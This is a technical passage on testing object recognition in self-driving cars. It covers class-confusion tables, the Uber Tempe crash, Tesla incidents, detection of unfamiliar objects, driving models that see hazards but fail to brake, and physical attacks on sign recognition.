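Training makes the problem worse. According to Kyem and colleagues, when vehicles dominate a dataset, the corrections they cause during training overwhelm those from rarer classes. They use a common remedy, giving examples of rare classes more weight, but this distorts the confidence scores. A network trained as if motorcycles and cars were equally common would give lamps with a glint a 95% score for "motorcycle", although the true probability on our imaginary road is 9%. It would correctly identify 40 motorcycles but mislabel 398 cars as motorcycles. Whether finding those motorcycles justifies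 mislabeling the cars depends on how much harm each kind of mistake causes. A planner shouldn't treat the 95% as a probability unless someone has corrected it for the real proportions of motorcycles and cars.

### Backgrounds and labels

A network uses whatever in the image helps to predict the label, including what surrounds the object. Most pedestrians in driving data are on pavements or crossings, and most traffic lights hang over junctions. The surroundings help the network recognise an object that covers only a few pixels, but they also make it less likely to recognise a person walking along a motorway.

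Testers can measure how much the system relies on the background by cutting a pedestrian out of one image and pasting her into others at the same size and brightness. If the system gives her a score of 0.9 on a crossing and 0.4 on a motorway, the difference comes from the background. Pasting leaves artificial edges that can also affect the score, so the comparison needs a control, in which the testers paste her into a second crossing scene and check that the score stays close to 0.9.

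A test can only reveal confusion between classes that its labels distinguish. The annotators of TruckDrive used 85 classes, which Ghilotti and colleagues merged into nine. One of the nine, "road obstructions", contains lost cargo, potholes and cones. Another combines buses with single-unit trucks, motorhomes and trailers. A detector trained and scored on the nine classes isn't penalized for mistaking a pothole for a cone or a school bus for a single-unit truck, although a planner should respond differently to each. A tester should therefore ask for the original labels, even though merging makes sense when some classes have few examples.

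Inconsistent labels cause a different problem. If half the annotators label a person pushing a bicycle as a pedestrian and the other half as a cyclist, a network trained on their labels will give both classes about the same score. A slight change in the person's posture can then change the reported class from one frame to the next.

Wrong labels also distort results most for the rarest classes. In the example with 10,000 lamp pairs, suppose annotators mislabel one car in 200 as a motorcycle. That adds about 50 cars to the 50 real motorcycles, so half of the test's "motorcycles" are cars. Only 0.5% of all labels are wrong, but the results for motorcycles are unreliable. A rare class is small enough to check by hand. For distant objects, annotators can identify the object in a later frame, when the self-driving car is closer, and apply that label to the same tracked object in earlier frames.

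### Pictures, the moon and motorcycles

Image-recognition software can mistake a picture of an object for the object itself. The MIT Technology Review article *This Image Is Why Self-Driving Cars Come Loaded with Many Types of Sensors* describes an image from Cognata, a company that makes driving simulators, in which software mistook cyclists pictured on the back of a van for real ones. A printed cyclist has the shape and colours of a real one, so a detector that relies only on those will report a cyclist. This example is a single image from a company that sells software for testing such cases, and no crash was involved.

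The estimated position is also wrong. If the picture is half life-size and the van is 20 metres ahead, the known-size method places the cyclist 40 metres away, beyond the van. The supposed cyclist also travels at exactly the van's speed. Software can use these contradictions to reject the detection. Discarding every cyclist whose box lies inside a van's box would be risky, though, because a real cyclist riding behind the van can look the same in a single frame.

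In July 2021 a Tesla driver posted a video in which his car mistook the moon for an amber traffic light. The AI Incident Database lists the video along with press coverage. The moon was unusually yellow, and according to SlashGear's *Tesla Autopilot System Thinks The Moon Is A Yellow Light*, the driver said that the car slowed noticeably but not firmly. The moon appears about half a degree across, the same as a 30-centimetre traffic lamp 34 metres away. If the car approached at 15 m/s, a real lamp at that distance would double in apparent size in just over a second, while the moon would stay the same size. Checking whether the light grew as the car moved would therefore have exposed the error.

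The video is good evidence that the software made this mistake, but we have only the driver's word that the car slowed down, and nobody has published how often this happened. The evidence of errors with other signs is weaker. Levin reports in *Tesla's Full Self-Driving tech keeps getting fooled by the moon* that owners described similar errors with billboards and Burger King signs, but these are anecdotes, not tests.

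Three fatal collisions in the summer of 2022 resemble the example with the lamps. Insurance Journal (2022) describes two of them. A Tesla Model Y and the motorcycle ahead of it collided on a freeway in Riverside, California, at 4:47 a.m. on 7 July, and a Model 3 hit the back of a Harley-Davidson near Draper, Utah, at about 1:09 a.m. on 24 July. CBS News reports that NHTSA suspected Tesla's driver assistance was in use in both. The third collision happened in Palm Beach County, Florida, at 2:11 a.m. on 26 August. Egypt Independent reports that the driver was impaired and that crash data submitted to NHTSA showed Autopilot was engaged.

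None of these accounts reveals what the software took the motorcycles for. NHTSA later reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, object or person in its path. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) attributes such crashes to inattentive drivers in situations that Autopilot could not detect or respond to, and doesn't discuss motorcycles separately. The agency could measure how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the crashes, and in 59 of those the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds.

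The software may have mistaken the motorcycles' lamps for those of a distant car, missed the motorcycles altogether, or detected them correctly and failed to brake. The stored object lists from the cars could show which happened. A list with a car 200 metres ahead would suggest that the software confused the lamps, an empty list would suggest that it missed the motorcycle, and a list with a motorcycle at the right distance would suggest a fault in the planner.

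### A confusion table for each distance

To find confusions before they cause a crash, testers compare the objects the system reported with those that were actually there. They first match each report to a real object by position, ignoring the class. If they also required the class to match, a motorcycle reported as a car would be recorded as a missed motorcycle and an unrelated false alarm, and the results would not show the confusion. For each true class, they then count how often the system reported each possible class, keeping separate counts for each distance band and for day and night.

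Testers must sort objects into the distance bands by true distance, measured independently of the system. If they used the system's own estimates, the motorcycle at 60 metres would be grouped with objects at 210 metres, where a mistake looks excusable.

Here is an invented table for vehicles 50 to 150 metres away at night:

| True object | Reported as car | Reported as truck | Reported as motorcycle | Not reported | Total |
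|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 9,300 | 60 | 10 | 130 | 9,500 |
| Truck | 30 | 405 | 0 | 15 | 450 |
| Motorcycle | 28 | 0 | 12 | 10 | 50 |
| No vehicle | 40 | 5 | 3 | – | 48 |

The system classified 9,717 of the 10,000 real vehicles correctly (97.2%), but it named only 12 of the 50 motorcycles correctly and reported 28 as cars. Overall accuracy is almost useless for finding this problem, because it would fall by just 0.02 percentage points if the developers removed the motorcycle class and the software reported all of those objects as cars.

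The last row counts cases where the system reported a vehicle that did not exist, such as when it mistook a picture on a van for a real vehicle. In a similar table for traffic lights, this row would include the moon mistaken for a light. The row also counts toward each column's total, which shows how often the system used a label. Of the 25 objects that the system called motorcycles, only 12 were motorcycles.

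Each vehicle should count once in such a table, however many frames it appears in, because a hundred images of one motorcycle provide little more evidence than one. With 28 of 50 motorcycles misnamed, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 69%. That range is narrow enough to show a problem, but a test would need many more motorcycles to show that an improved version has a low error rate.

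### Weighing the confusions

Which confusion to fix first depends on how harmful each one is as well as how often it happens. Suppose that reporting a motorcycle as a car is 100 times as harmful as any other confusion in the table. If every other confusion counts as one unit of harm, the 28 misnamed motorcycles account for 2,800 units and the other 100 confusions account for 100. About a fifth of the confusions then cause 97% of the harm.

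Testers should judge how serious each confusion is from the planner's behaviour. They can run the planner twice on the same situation, once with the correct object and once with the wrong class and the wrong distance that comes with it, and compare how closely the car approaches the object and how hard it has to brake. Piazzoni and colleagues' method of supplying the object list directly suits this comparison. If the car behaves the same both times, the confusion has no effect in that situation, though it may have a serious one at a higher speed.

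Needless braking is also harmful, but often only slightly. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which closed an investigation into unexpected braking in an estimated 695,000 Teslas, identified no collisions. But drivers typically pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and a driverless car has nobody to do that.

The penalties for each mistake also change what the car should do when the class is uncertain. In the example with the glint, the probability of a motorcycle 60 metres ahead was 9%. Treating the object as a car has an expected penalty of 0.09 × 100, or 9, while treating it as a motorcycle has an expected penalty of 0.91 × 1, or about 0.9. The planner should therefore prepare for a motorcycle even though a car is ten times as probable. It can do this only if the software passes on both possibilities and their probabilities, rather than just the most probable class.

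Some scores give partial credit when the system confuses similar classes. They arrange the classes in a tree, for instance from "road user" to "motor vehicle" to "four-wheeled vehicle" to "car", and base the credit on how many levels the true and reported classes share. If the top level adds 0 to the score and each level below it adds 1/3, a truck reported as a car scores 2/3, because only the last level is wrong. A motorcycle reported as a car scores 1/3, and a pedestrian reported as a car scores 0.

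Such a score usefully rewards a system that answers "motor vehicle" when it can't identify the type. This would be the best answer for the two lamps, especially if the system added that the distance might be anything from 60 to 210 metres. But the tree groups objects by what they are, which can differ greatly from the risk of confusing them. A system that reports an ambulance as a delivery van scores 2/3 or more, even though other traffic has to give way only to the ambulance. Testers should therefore report partial credit alongside the risk of the confusions, never in place of it.

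### Missed, misplaced or misnamed

A low average precision does not reveal what went wrong. Testers can find out by examining every real object for which the system has no correct report and looking for the report whose box overlaps it most. With typical thresholds, the sorting works like this:

| Best overlapping report | Error |
|---|---|
| Overlap ratio at least 0.5, wrong class | Misnamed |
| Overlap ratio from 0.1 to 0.5, right class | Misplaced |
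| Overlap ratio from 0.1 to 0.5, wrong class | Misplaced and misnamed |
| No report with a ratio of at least 0.1 | Missed |

The testers then correct one type of error at a time and recalculate the score. If correcting all the names raises the score from 0.40 to 0.55 and correcting all the positions raises it to 0.45, the developers should work on classification first. For a quicker check, the testers can treat all objects as one class and score the same boxes again. A large increase means the detector finds the objects but misnames them.

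On TruckDrive, the scores of the best image detector that Ghilotti and colleagues tested fall steeply with distance. These scores combine misses, wrong positions and wrong names, so the detector might be missing distant cars or mistaking them for trucks, and each problem would need a different repair.

Two other scores for the same detector show part of the effect of position errors. Over all distances, it scored 0.542 when a box needed an overlap ratio of at least 0.5, and 0.403 when it needed at least 0.75. Loosely fitting boxes therefore lower the stricter score by about 0.14. The rest of the gap to a perfect score of 1 comes from misses, false alarms, wrong names and boxes that are further off, in unknown proportions. Anyone with the labels and the detector's output can separate these errors by making a confusion table for each distance band.

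### What a changing class did in Tempe

All these tables treat the class as a single answer per object. In practice the answer can change several times a second, and the Uber crash in Tempe shows what that does to the rest of the system. The car had a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, according to the NTSB report. It therefore did not have to infer the woman's distance from her size. The system still misnamed her, over and over, as the investigators' timeline shows:

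| Seconds before impact | Reported class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between standing still and along that lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along that lane |
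| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal that depended on its class. For vehicles and bicycles in a lane, the goal was normally to follow that lane. The system treated objects it could not identify with less caution. It gave objects classed as "other" no goal, assumed they would stay where they were, and did not consider them possible obstacles unless they were directly in the car's path.

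Each time the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it also discarded her earlier positions. Without them it could not calculate her speed, so it usually predicted that she would stand still. When the classification stayed the same for a moment, the software predicted that she would move along the lane, at right angles to the direction she was walking.

The system could have predicted the danger from her positions alone. At 3.9 seconds before the impact, she had just entered the 4.1-metre-wide lane to the left of the car's. At an ordinary walking speed of 1.4 m/s, she would cover 5.5 metres in the time remaining and be 1.4 metres inside the car's lane when it arrived. The car was 74 metres away, travelling at 20 m/s. Within Uber's limits on how hard the car could brake and how quickly the braking could build up, it needed about 42 metres to stop. It could have taken another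 second and a half to confirm the prediction and still stopped in time.

IEEE Spectrum's account that the software recognised pedestrians only near crosswalks matches a sentence in the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, which preceded the final report. But the *Vehicle Automation Report* also describes how the software could predict a path for pedestrians away from crosswalks, provided it continually classed them as pedestrians. The final report states that the system could identify pedestrians but would not assign them the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. In this case it never identified her as a pedestrian, so it also could not use her observed speed to predict her path.

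The planner was designed to suppress braking for one second after the system recognised an emergency. The system recognised this one 1.2 seconds before impact, so the delay left only 0.2 seconds to brake. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms might otherwise cause extreme manoeuvres. Frequent perception errors had therefore led the developers to weaken the response to real dangers. The company had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving. When Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash with a dummy pushing a bicycle, a standard car of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

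Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times before the crash, and their operators had occasionally encountered people crossing away from crosswalks. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its class changes, and to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It then simulated the crash with a September 2018 version of the software. The company reported that this version classified the woman correctly at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and braked in time. Uber made several changes at once, so the result doesn't show which one mattered most. Uber also ran the test itself, on a crash it already knew about, so it's unclear whether the software would do as well with a person pushing a pram.

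Testers can look for the same fault by counting how often an object's class changes while the system tracks it. A confusion table does not show these changes. Suppose one system gives one object in ten the wrong class for as long as it is tracked, and another gives every object the wrong class in one frame out of ten, at random. Both are right in 90% of frames, but at ten frames per second, the second system changes an object's class nearly twice a second on average. If the software discards past positions at each change, it rarely has more than a second of history for any object.

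Testers can check the prediction step directly using only a recorded track of someone walking across a road. They keep the positions, change the class by hand every half second, and compare the predicted paths with those for the unaltered track. Some difference is reasonable, because cyclists and pedestrians move differently. But if the prediction switches between crossing the road and standing still while the recorded positions show a steady walk, the software has the fault that investigators found in Tempe.

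## Testing unfamiliar objects and deliberate deception

A confusion table covers only the classes a detector is designed to recognize, but roads also contain other objects, such as a sofa that has fallen off a trailer. The detector may report the sofa as a known class, such as a car, or treat it as background and report nothing. Reporting nothing is usually worse, because the planner then has no obstacle to avoid.

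Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* that detectors learn not to detect unlabelled objects. Training penalises every report that matches no label, so if sofas appear in the training images but no annotator has labelled them, reporting one counts as a false alarm.

The type of error depends partly on how much the object resembles something on the list. In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on everyday photographs or on driving images, then tested them on photographs of objects from other classes. The detectors were more likely to locate objects that resembled a known class, such as a fox when the list included dogs, but also more likely to label them as that class. They mostly missed objects that resembled nothing on the list. In one older test set,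 a detector trained on driving images detected nothing in 59% of the pictures.

### Why confidence is a poor warning

The usual way of calculating a detector's confidence discards the information that would show it is less sure about a sofa than about a car. The network first gives each class a raw score, which can be any number. A function called *softmax* then turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

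Suppose the classes are car, truck and motorcycle, and a real car gets raw scores of 2, 1 and 0. The powers of e are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. Now suppose the sofa gets −6, −7 and −8, meaning that it resembles none of the three. The powers are 0.00248, 0.00091 and 0.00034. Each is about 3,000 times smaller than the car's, but so is their total, so the probabilities are again 67%, 24% and 9%. Softmax keeps only the differences between the scores. Its 67% is the probability that the object is a car, assuming that it is a car, a truck or a motorcycle.

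Some detectors convert each class's score separately, using 1 / (1 + *e*^−score). This turns a score of 2 into 88% and a score of −6 into 0.2%. The sofa then falls below the confidence threshold, so the detector drops it instead of assigning it the wrong class. Raw scores can mislead too, because a network may give a high score to an unfamiliar object that shares some features with a known class.

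### Scoring how unfamiliar an object is

One remedy is to calculate a separate score for unfamiliarity. A simple one is the logarithm of the total that softmax divides by. It is 2.4 for the car above and −5.6 for the sofa, so a threshold between those values would separate the two objects. Other methods measure how far the network's internal description of an object is from its descriptions of the training objects.

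The threshold determines how many familiar objects the system flags by mistake. Montoya and colleagues set it to pass 95% of known objects as familiar and flag the other 5%. At the earlier example's rate of 2,000 obstacles an hour, that would cause 100 false alarms an hour. Even with that many false alarms, the methods found only about 14% of the unfamiliar objects that resembled known ones. They found between 3% and 9% of the objects that differed most from known ones, depending on the kind of method.

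These results are so low mainly because the methods only score objects that the detector has already reported. Common evaluations hide this problem because they count only those objects. Suppose a test contains 100 unfamiliar objects, the detector draws boxes around 10 of them, and the unfamiliarity score flags 9 of the 10. Such an evaluation gives 90%, although the system failed to flag 91 of the 100 objects.

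Methods that score every pixel avoid this gap. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) evaluates them with a standard measure, the share of ordinary pixels flagged by mistake when the threshold is low enough to find 95% of the unfamiliar ones. Small percentages can mislead here too, because 1% of a 1,920 by 1,080 image is about 20,700 pixels, enough to fill a square 144 pixels wide in the middle of the road.

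An unfamiliar object may also be harmless. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) shows older methods flagging ordinary tree trunks in a forest as unknown objects. That test used lidar, but a camera system developed in cities could make the same mistake on a forest road.

### Adding a class for unknown objects

Ilyas and colleagues instead trained the detector to report unfamiliar objects as a separate class. They asked ChatGPT for objects that would be unusual in a street and used an image generator to add them to real street scenes. A second detector checked that each object had appeared and drew a box around it. They then trained an ordinary detector on about 82,000 real objects and 15,600 artificial ones, labelling the artificial ones as a single extra class.

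They compared the result with the same kind of detector without the extra class, and with VOS, an established method that scores unfamiliarity. For the detector without the extra class, any box around the object counted, whatever name the detector gave it. The test images were real:

| Detector | RoadObstacle (557 objects) | LostAndFound (1,928 objects) | RoadAnomaly (731 objects) |
|---|---|---|---|
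| VOS | 3% found, 17 false alarms | 17% found, 921 false alarms | 40% found, 2,359 false alarms |
| Known classes only | 25% found, 144 false alarms | 29% found, 3,932 false alarms | 61% found, 6,772 false alarms |
| With an extra class | 85% found, 471 false alarms | 65% found, 2,565 false alarms | 57% found, 1,222 false alarms |

On LostAndFound, which contains lost cargo and similar small obstacles, the detector with the extra class found more than twice as many objects as the one without it and raised fewer false alarms. On RoadObstacle it found the most objects but also raised the most false alarms, and about half of its reports were wrong, so the percentages alone exaggerate its advantage. These counts can't be converted into false alarms per hour of driving, because the test images show unusual objects far more often than a normal drive would.

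The extra class also made the detector slightly worse at recognising known objects. Its average precision fell by 0.012 for cars, 0.024 for motorcycles and 0.035 for bicycles. Ilyas and colleagues attribute most of the loss to rare classes. The artificial objects had replaced some examples of these classes in the training images. A developer could probably avoid part of the loss by painting new objects only onto empty road.

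### Maps of occupied space

A planner can often avoid an object without identifying it, as long as the car detects that something solid is in the way. An *occupancy map* divides the space around the car into small cells, and a neural network estimates whether each one is occupied. Developers can train the network using distances measured by lidar, without naming any objects. A sofa in the road then appears as a cluster of occupied cells, and the planner steers around it or stops.

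The size of the cells limits what the map can show. A space 80 metres square and 6.4 metres high contains 640,000 cells if each is a cube 0.4 metres wide. A strip of tyre 15 centimetres high fills less than half the height of one cell and may not appear on the map. Halving the width of the cells makes small objects easier to represent but requires eight times as many.

False alarms also add up over so many cells. Suppose the network wrongly marks one empty cell in 100,000 as full. A path 2 metres wide, 2 metres high and 40 metres long contains 2,500 cells. At ten frames per second, a false obstacle would appear in it about every four seconds. The software can require several neighbouring cells to be full for several frames, but this delays its response to real objects and may make it miss small ones.

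In a vision-only system, the map also depends on the network's distance estimates. If the network has learned to estimate distance partly from familiar shapes, it may place an unfamiliar object in the wrong cells or mark the cells it occupies as empty. Even a map that does not classify objects therefore needs to be tested with unfamiliar ones.

*Detecting What Matters* (2025) uses a related idea and shows how to set up such a test. It labels objects harmful or harmless by their position relative to a danger zone, regardless of what they are. The test scenes come from CARLA, a driving simulator, and contain about four unfamiliar objects, of types absent from training, for every ten familiar ones. The same split would work for an occupancy map. Testers would count the unfamiliar objects whose cells the map left empty, and the empty stretches of road where it reported an obstacle.

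### Detectors that accept a description

Other detectors search for whatever a user describes in words. They turn the text and each image region into lists of numbers and report the regions whose numbers are close to the text's. They are trained on huge collections of captioned pictures, so they can find a sofa on a road even if no driving dataset labels sofas.

However, someone has to write the description before the sofa appears. A general word such as "obstacle" avoids the need to predict the object, but the choice of word affects the results. Ilyas and colleagues trained one of these detectors, Grounding DINO, with the artificial objects described above. When they named the extra class "anomaly" instead of "OOD", researchers' abbreviation for "out-of-distribution", the detector's average precision rose from 0.214 to 0.269 on RoadAnomaly but fell from 0.274 to 0.257 on LostAndFound.

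Grounding DINO scored 0.483 on RoadObstacle and 0.264 on LostAndFound without training on the artificial objects, and 0.543 and 0.292 with it. The detector is therefore a good starting point even without that training, especially since it had no examples from these roads. But a developer would still have to measure how often it reports an obstacle on an empty road.

### Driving models that can describe the hazard

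A *vision-language model* takes images and text as input and outputs text. Some developers now build the whole driving system on such a model, hoping it can apply general knowledge to strange situations. *2COOOL* (2025), the announcement of a workshop on unlabelled hazards, gives the usual reason: a model trained on the web may identify an object that nobody labelled in driving data.

In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) tested whether these systems also act on what they recognise. They inserted a pedestrian or a stopped car into real driving scenes, at a point the recording car reached 0.5 to 2 seconds later. They then compared each planned path with the plan for the unedited scene, so any difference had to come from the inserted object. They tested four models built on vision-language models and two built on video generators, using 3,228 scenes from one dataset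 and 1,045 from another.

All six models reacted weakly. Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5 had the best result, but its plans still led to a collision in 62% of scenes when a pedestrian stood two seconds ahead. The car usually had room to stop. At 40 km/h, the highest speed in the test, the pedestrian was 22 metres away, and a car braking hard, at 8 m/s², stops in about 8 metres.

The two Alpamayo models write a short explanation before planning a path. In tests with pedestrians, the explanation usually mentioned the pedestrian and called for slowing or stopping, but the path didn't follow it, so recognition was rarely the problem. Even when Theodoridis and colleagues explicitly instructed the models to stop immediately, most plans still led to a collision. With stopped cars, recognition was also a problem, as the models described the car as stationary in at most a third of cases.

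*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) found the same gap in Alpamayo 1.5. Adding the missing constraint while the model generated its path cut the share of plans that entered the obstacle's footprint from 58.1% to 14.5%, without retraining. The model could evidently produce a braking plan, but its recognition of the hazard had too little influence on the plan it chose.

Training can also help. Theodoridis and colleagues briefly trained ReCogDrive, one of the six models, on edited scenes in which the right response was to brake. They included an equal number of scenes with the object beside the path, so that the model wouldn't learn to brake whenever it detected signs of editing. Before this training, reacting to the inserted objects raised the share of safe plans by only 0.5 percentage points. Afterwards, it raised the share by 41.4 points, and by 28.1 points for standing animals, which had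 not appeared in the edited training scenes.

They also checked for needless braking. In 0.9% of the unedited scenes, or about 29 of 3,228, the retrained model planned to travel a distance at least 20% shorter than before. Some of those plans may have been sensible, but a developer would have to look at each one to tell. Because the scenes were recordings, the test could not show whether a late reaction in the next plan would have prevented the collision.

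### Building the test

A tester can start with recorded drives by holding a whole class of objects, such as animals, out of training. Removing every image that contains an animal tests how the system handles objects absent from its training data. Deleting only the labels tests how it handles objects that annotators overlooked, because the unlabelled animals left in the images train the detector to treat animals as background. Both tests are useful, but their results need to be reported separately.

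The held-out classes should include some that resemble known classes and some that don't, because Montoya and colleagues found that the typical error differs between the two groups. For a detector trained to recognize cars and trucks, a tractor would be a close class and a mattress a distant one.

Testers can then place real objects on a closed track and drive towards them, as in the test of detection range. They might use a mattress, a ladder, a rolled carpet and a model cow, each in several positions and kinds of light. A familiar object, such as a traffic cone, can be tested in the same place as a control. If the system misses both the ladder and the cone, the cause may be the light. The system passes if it reports an obstacle in the right place early enough for the car to stop, even if it mislabels the object.

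The misses mean little without the false alarms, because a system that reports obstacles everywhere misses none. The testers therefore run the system on ordinary drives, set the threshold to allow a chosen number of false alarms per hour, and count the misses on the track at that setting. Here is an invented comparison of two systems:

| False alarms allowed | System A misses | System B misses |
|---|---|---|
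| 20 an hour | 10% | 25% |
| 1 an hour | 40% | 30% |
| 1 every 10 hours | 65% | 38% |

System B is better at any false-alarm rate that passengers would accept. System A looks better if its developer reports only the top row, but a car that brakes for nothing 20 times an hour is unusable. The ordinary drives have to be long enough to measure the chosen rate, and 100 hours would contain only about ten false alarms at the strictest setting.

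Repeated runs towards the same mattress test only one kind of object. A system that detects all 30 different objects in a test could still miss almost 10% of objects chosen in the same way.

### When an unseen object has been seen before

An object can be absent from the driving data even though the network has been trained on it before. Most developers start from a network that someone else has trained on a large general collection of images, a step called *pretraining*. The detectors in Ilyas and colleagues' comparison of network types started from weights trained on COCO or on larger collections. COCO has a class for sheep, and RoadAnomaly contains pictures of sheep, so a detector that finds them as "unknown objects" may be using what it learned from labelled sheep during pretraining.

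The artificial objects could cause a similar leak, since 20 of the 90 kinds on ChatGPT's list also appeared in the test sets. To check this, Ilyas and colleagues retrained without those 20 and, for comparison, without 20 kinds that appeared in none of the test sets. With Grounding DINO, the score on LostAndFound fell from 0.292 to 0.256 without the overlapping kinds and to 0.251 without the comparison kinds, so the loss probably came from less variety in training. However, this check doesn't remove anything learned in pretraining.

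The animals in ReactBench-AD were likewise absent only from the last stage of training, since the underlying vision-language model had almost certainly encountered animals in web data. Montoya and colleagues found people and dining tables in test sets that were supposed to contain no known classes, so correctly detecting a person counted as an error. The researchers had to inspect the images by hand because some of these objects had no labels.

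Pretraining on images of sheep helps a car handle sheep on the road, but it makes a test with sheep misleading if the developer uses the result to predict how the car will handle objects that were not in its training data. Testers should therefore ask which datasets were used at every stage of training. If nobody knows, testers can build objects, such as odd shapes made of foam and cloth, that are unlikely to resemble anything in a dataset collected from the web.

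### Altered signs on commercial cars

The objects discussed so far were unusual by accident, but someone can also design an image to cause an error, for instance by putting a printed pattern on a road sign so that software no longer detects the sign. The rarity of such errors in ordinary traffic doesn't limit the risk, because an attacker chooses the place and can repeat whatever works.

Researchers have reported high success rates for such attacks, but mostly on research models. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried three published attacks on four popular cars from 2023 and 2024, using stop signs and 25 mph signs. They tested 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, with three runs each. The attacks worked every time in two combinations and never in the other 28. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with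 an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

Both successes involved stop signs and the same car model, so an average over all the cars hides a serious weakness in one of them. The failures are also uncertain, because an attack that fails in all three trials could still have a true success rate of up to 63%. Wang and colleagues tested at 5 mph on sunny afternoons and judged the result by the sign shown on the car's display, so the experiment doesn't show how a self-driving car would have moved.

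The researchers think memory explains part of the difference. Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory for at least 60 seconds after it disappeared, until they passed its position. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack must succeed at every moment when the car could detect the sign. If there are ten such moments and the attack has an independent 90% chance of success at each, it succeeds overall only 35% of the time.

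The same memory makes a false sign more dangerous, because the car has to accept it only once. If a false sign had an independent 10% chance of being accepted at each of ten moments, the car would accept it at least once 65% of the time. Memory can't fully explain why the attacks failed, however, because the car without it resisted every attack and the car that failed the stop-sign test had it.

These results cover printed patterns on signs, not pictures of people or objects printed on posters or projected onto the road. A projected pedestrian lies flat on the asphalt, so it changes shape differently from a standing person as the car approaches. Testers can check whether the software uses this difference by comparing its response to a picture with its response to a solid dummy in the same position. They should count how often the software ignores the dummy as carefully as how often it accepts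 the picture as real, since a check that rejects pictures too readily will also reject people.

### The painted wall

In March 2025 Mark Rober, a former NASA engineer with a popular YouTube channel, drove a Tesla towards a wall painted to match the road and sky behind it. George (2025) reports in *YouTuber Fools Tesla Autopilot With A Painted Wall (Updated)* that the Tesla crashed through the wall without braking, while a lidar-equipped Lexus from the sensor company Luminar stopped. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents, in *Tesla Autopilot Vulnerability Exposed in Demonstration Tests* (2025), classed the test as a hazard, since it harmed nobody.

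The wall fools a camera most easily in a single image. As the car approaches, the painted scene expands differently from a real one. Suppose the wall is 50 metres ahead and the car travels at 15 m/s. Over the next second, a real tree 200 metres away grows by 8% in the image, but a tree painted on the wall grows by 43%, as does everything else on the wall. Software that compares successive frames could therefore detect the wall without lidar.

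Critics objected to the test. George reports that Autopilot was apparently off during parts of it, that Rober used several takes, and that Luminar promoted the video. The Express Tribune quotes a viewer who claimed that no driver assistance was on when the car crashed. Rober also used Autopilot rather than the more advanced FSD. The video is thus weak evidence about Tesla's best software at the time, and it can't show that every vision-only system would fail.

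*Another YouTuber Attempted To Fool Tesla's FSD With A Fake Wall* (Dnistran, 2025) describes how a second YouTuber, Kyle Paul, repeated the test with FSD switched on. A Model Y with Tesla's older HW3 computer and cameras, running FSD version 12.5.4.2, did not detect the wall in any run, and the driver had to brake each time. A Cybertruck with the newer HW4 equipment and FSD version 13 stopped by itself every time. The objection about Autopilot therefore doesn't explain the older car's failure, and the Cybertruck's success shows that cameras alone can be enough to detect such a wall.

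We can't tell which change made the difference. The two vehicles had different cameras, computers and software, and viewers pointed out that the Cybertruck drove near dusk, when the wall stood out more from the sky. Notebookcheck's *Model Y HW3 vs HW4 fake wall crash test* also credits the newer hardware, but hardware and software tend to change together. Tesla has since replaced the software on both, so the 2025 results don't apply to the newer versions. EVwire reports that HW3 cars received a reduced form of version 14 from 29 June 2026, and S&P Global's *Tesla rolls out FSD v14.3 update with MLIR rewrite* reports a 2026 release of version 14.3 for HW4 cars.

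A better wall test would use the same car and software throughout, at the same time of day, with a recording that shows the system is on until the end. The testers would fix the number of runs in advance, publish all of them, and include runs towards an unpainted wall and on the open road. If the car stops for the plain wall but not for the painted one, the picture caused the failure. If it hits both, the software has a more general problem with walls, which a driver is far more likely to encounter.

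## Deciding whether lidar or radar should check the cameras

Lidar can detect a painted wall without recognising it, because its pulses bounce off the surface whatever picture is on it. But the Cybertruck also stopped for such a wall using only cameras. A developer can therefore either improve the camera software or add a sensor that fails for different reasons. The better choice depends on how many objects the other sensor detects that the cameras miss, and how many false alarms it adds.

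### What each sensor measures

A camera records light from other sources, so at night it depends on headlights, street lamps and the contrast between an object and its background. Of the three sensors, only the camera records colour and fine detail, so it is the best at identifying objects and the only one that can tell a red traffic light from a green one.

A lidar sends out its own pulses of light. If several return from a point 40 metres ahead and half a metre above the road, something solid is there, even if the software can't identify it. But the pulses spread out, so an object twice as far away receives a quarter as many. *CLOCs-R* (Beuck, Nguyen and Dhakal, 2026), a study of combining cameras, lidar and radar, describes a car 14 metres away that returned about 2,000 points and another at 63 metres that returned 39. By the same rule, the second car would return about four points at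 200 metres.

A radar measures speed directly, because an object's motion changes the frequency of the waves it reflects. Car radars reach 250 metres or more and work in fog and darkness, but they measure direction only roughly. If a radar can't separate directions less than 1.5 degrees apart, then at 150 metres it can't separate objects less than 4 metres apart, such as a stopped car and the guardrail beside it. It can use speed to tell a car from the guardrail only if the car is moving.

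Many radars also measure height poorly. *Watch Tesla Vision Development Explained By Company's AI Guru* (Yoney, 2021) lists manhole covers and overpasses as sources of false readings. Software that ignores stationary radar returns avoids braking for bridges, but it also ignores stopped cars.

### The case for cameras alone

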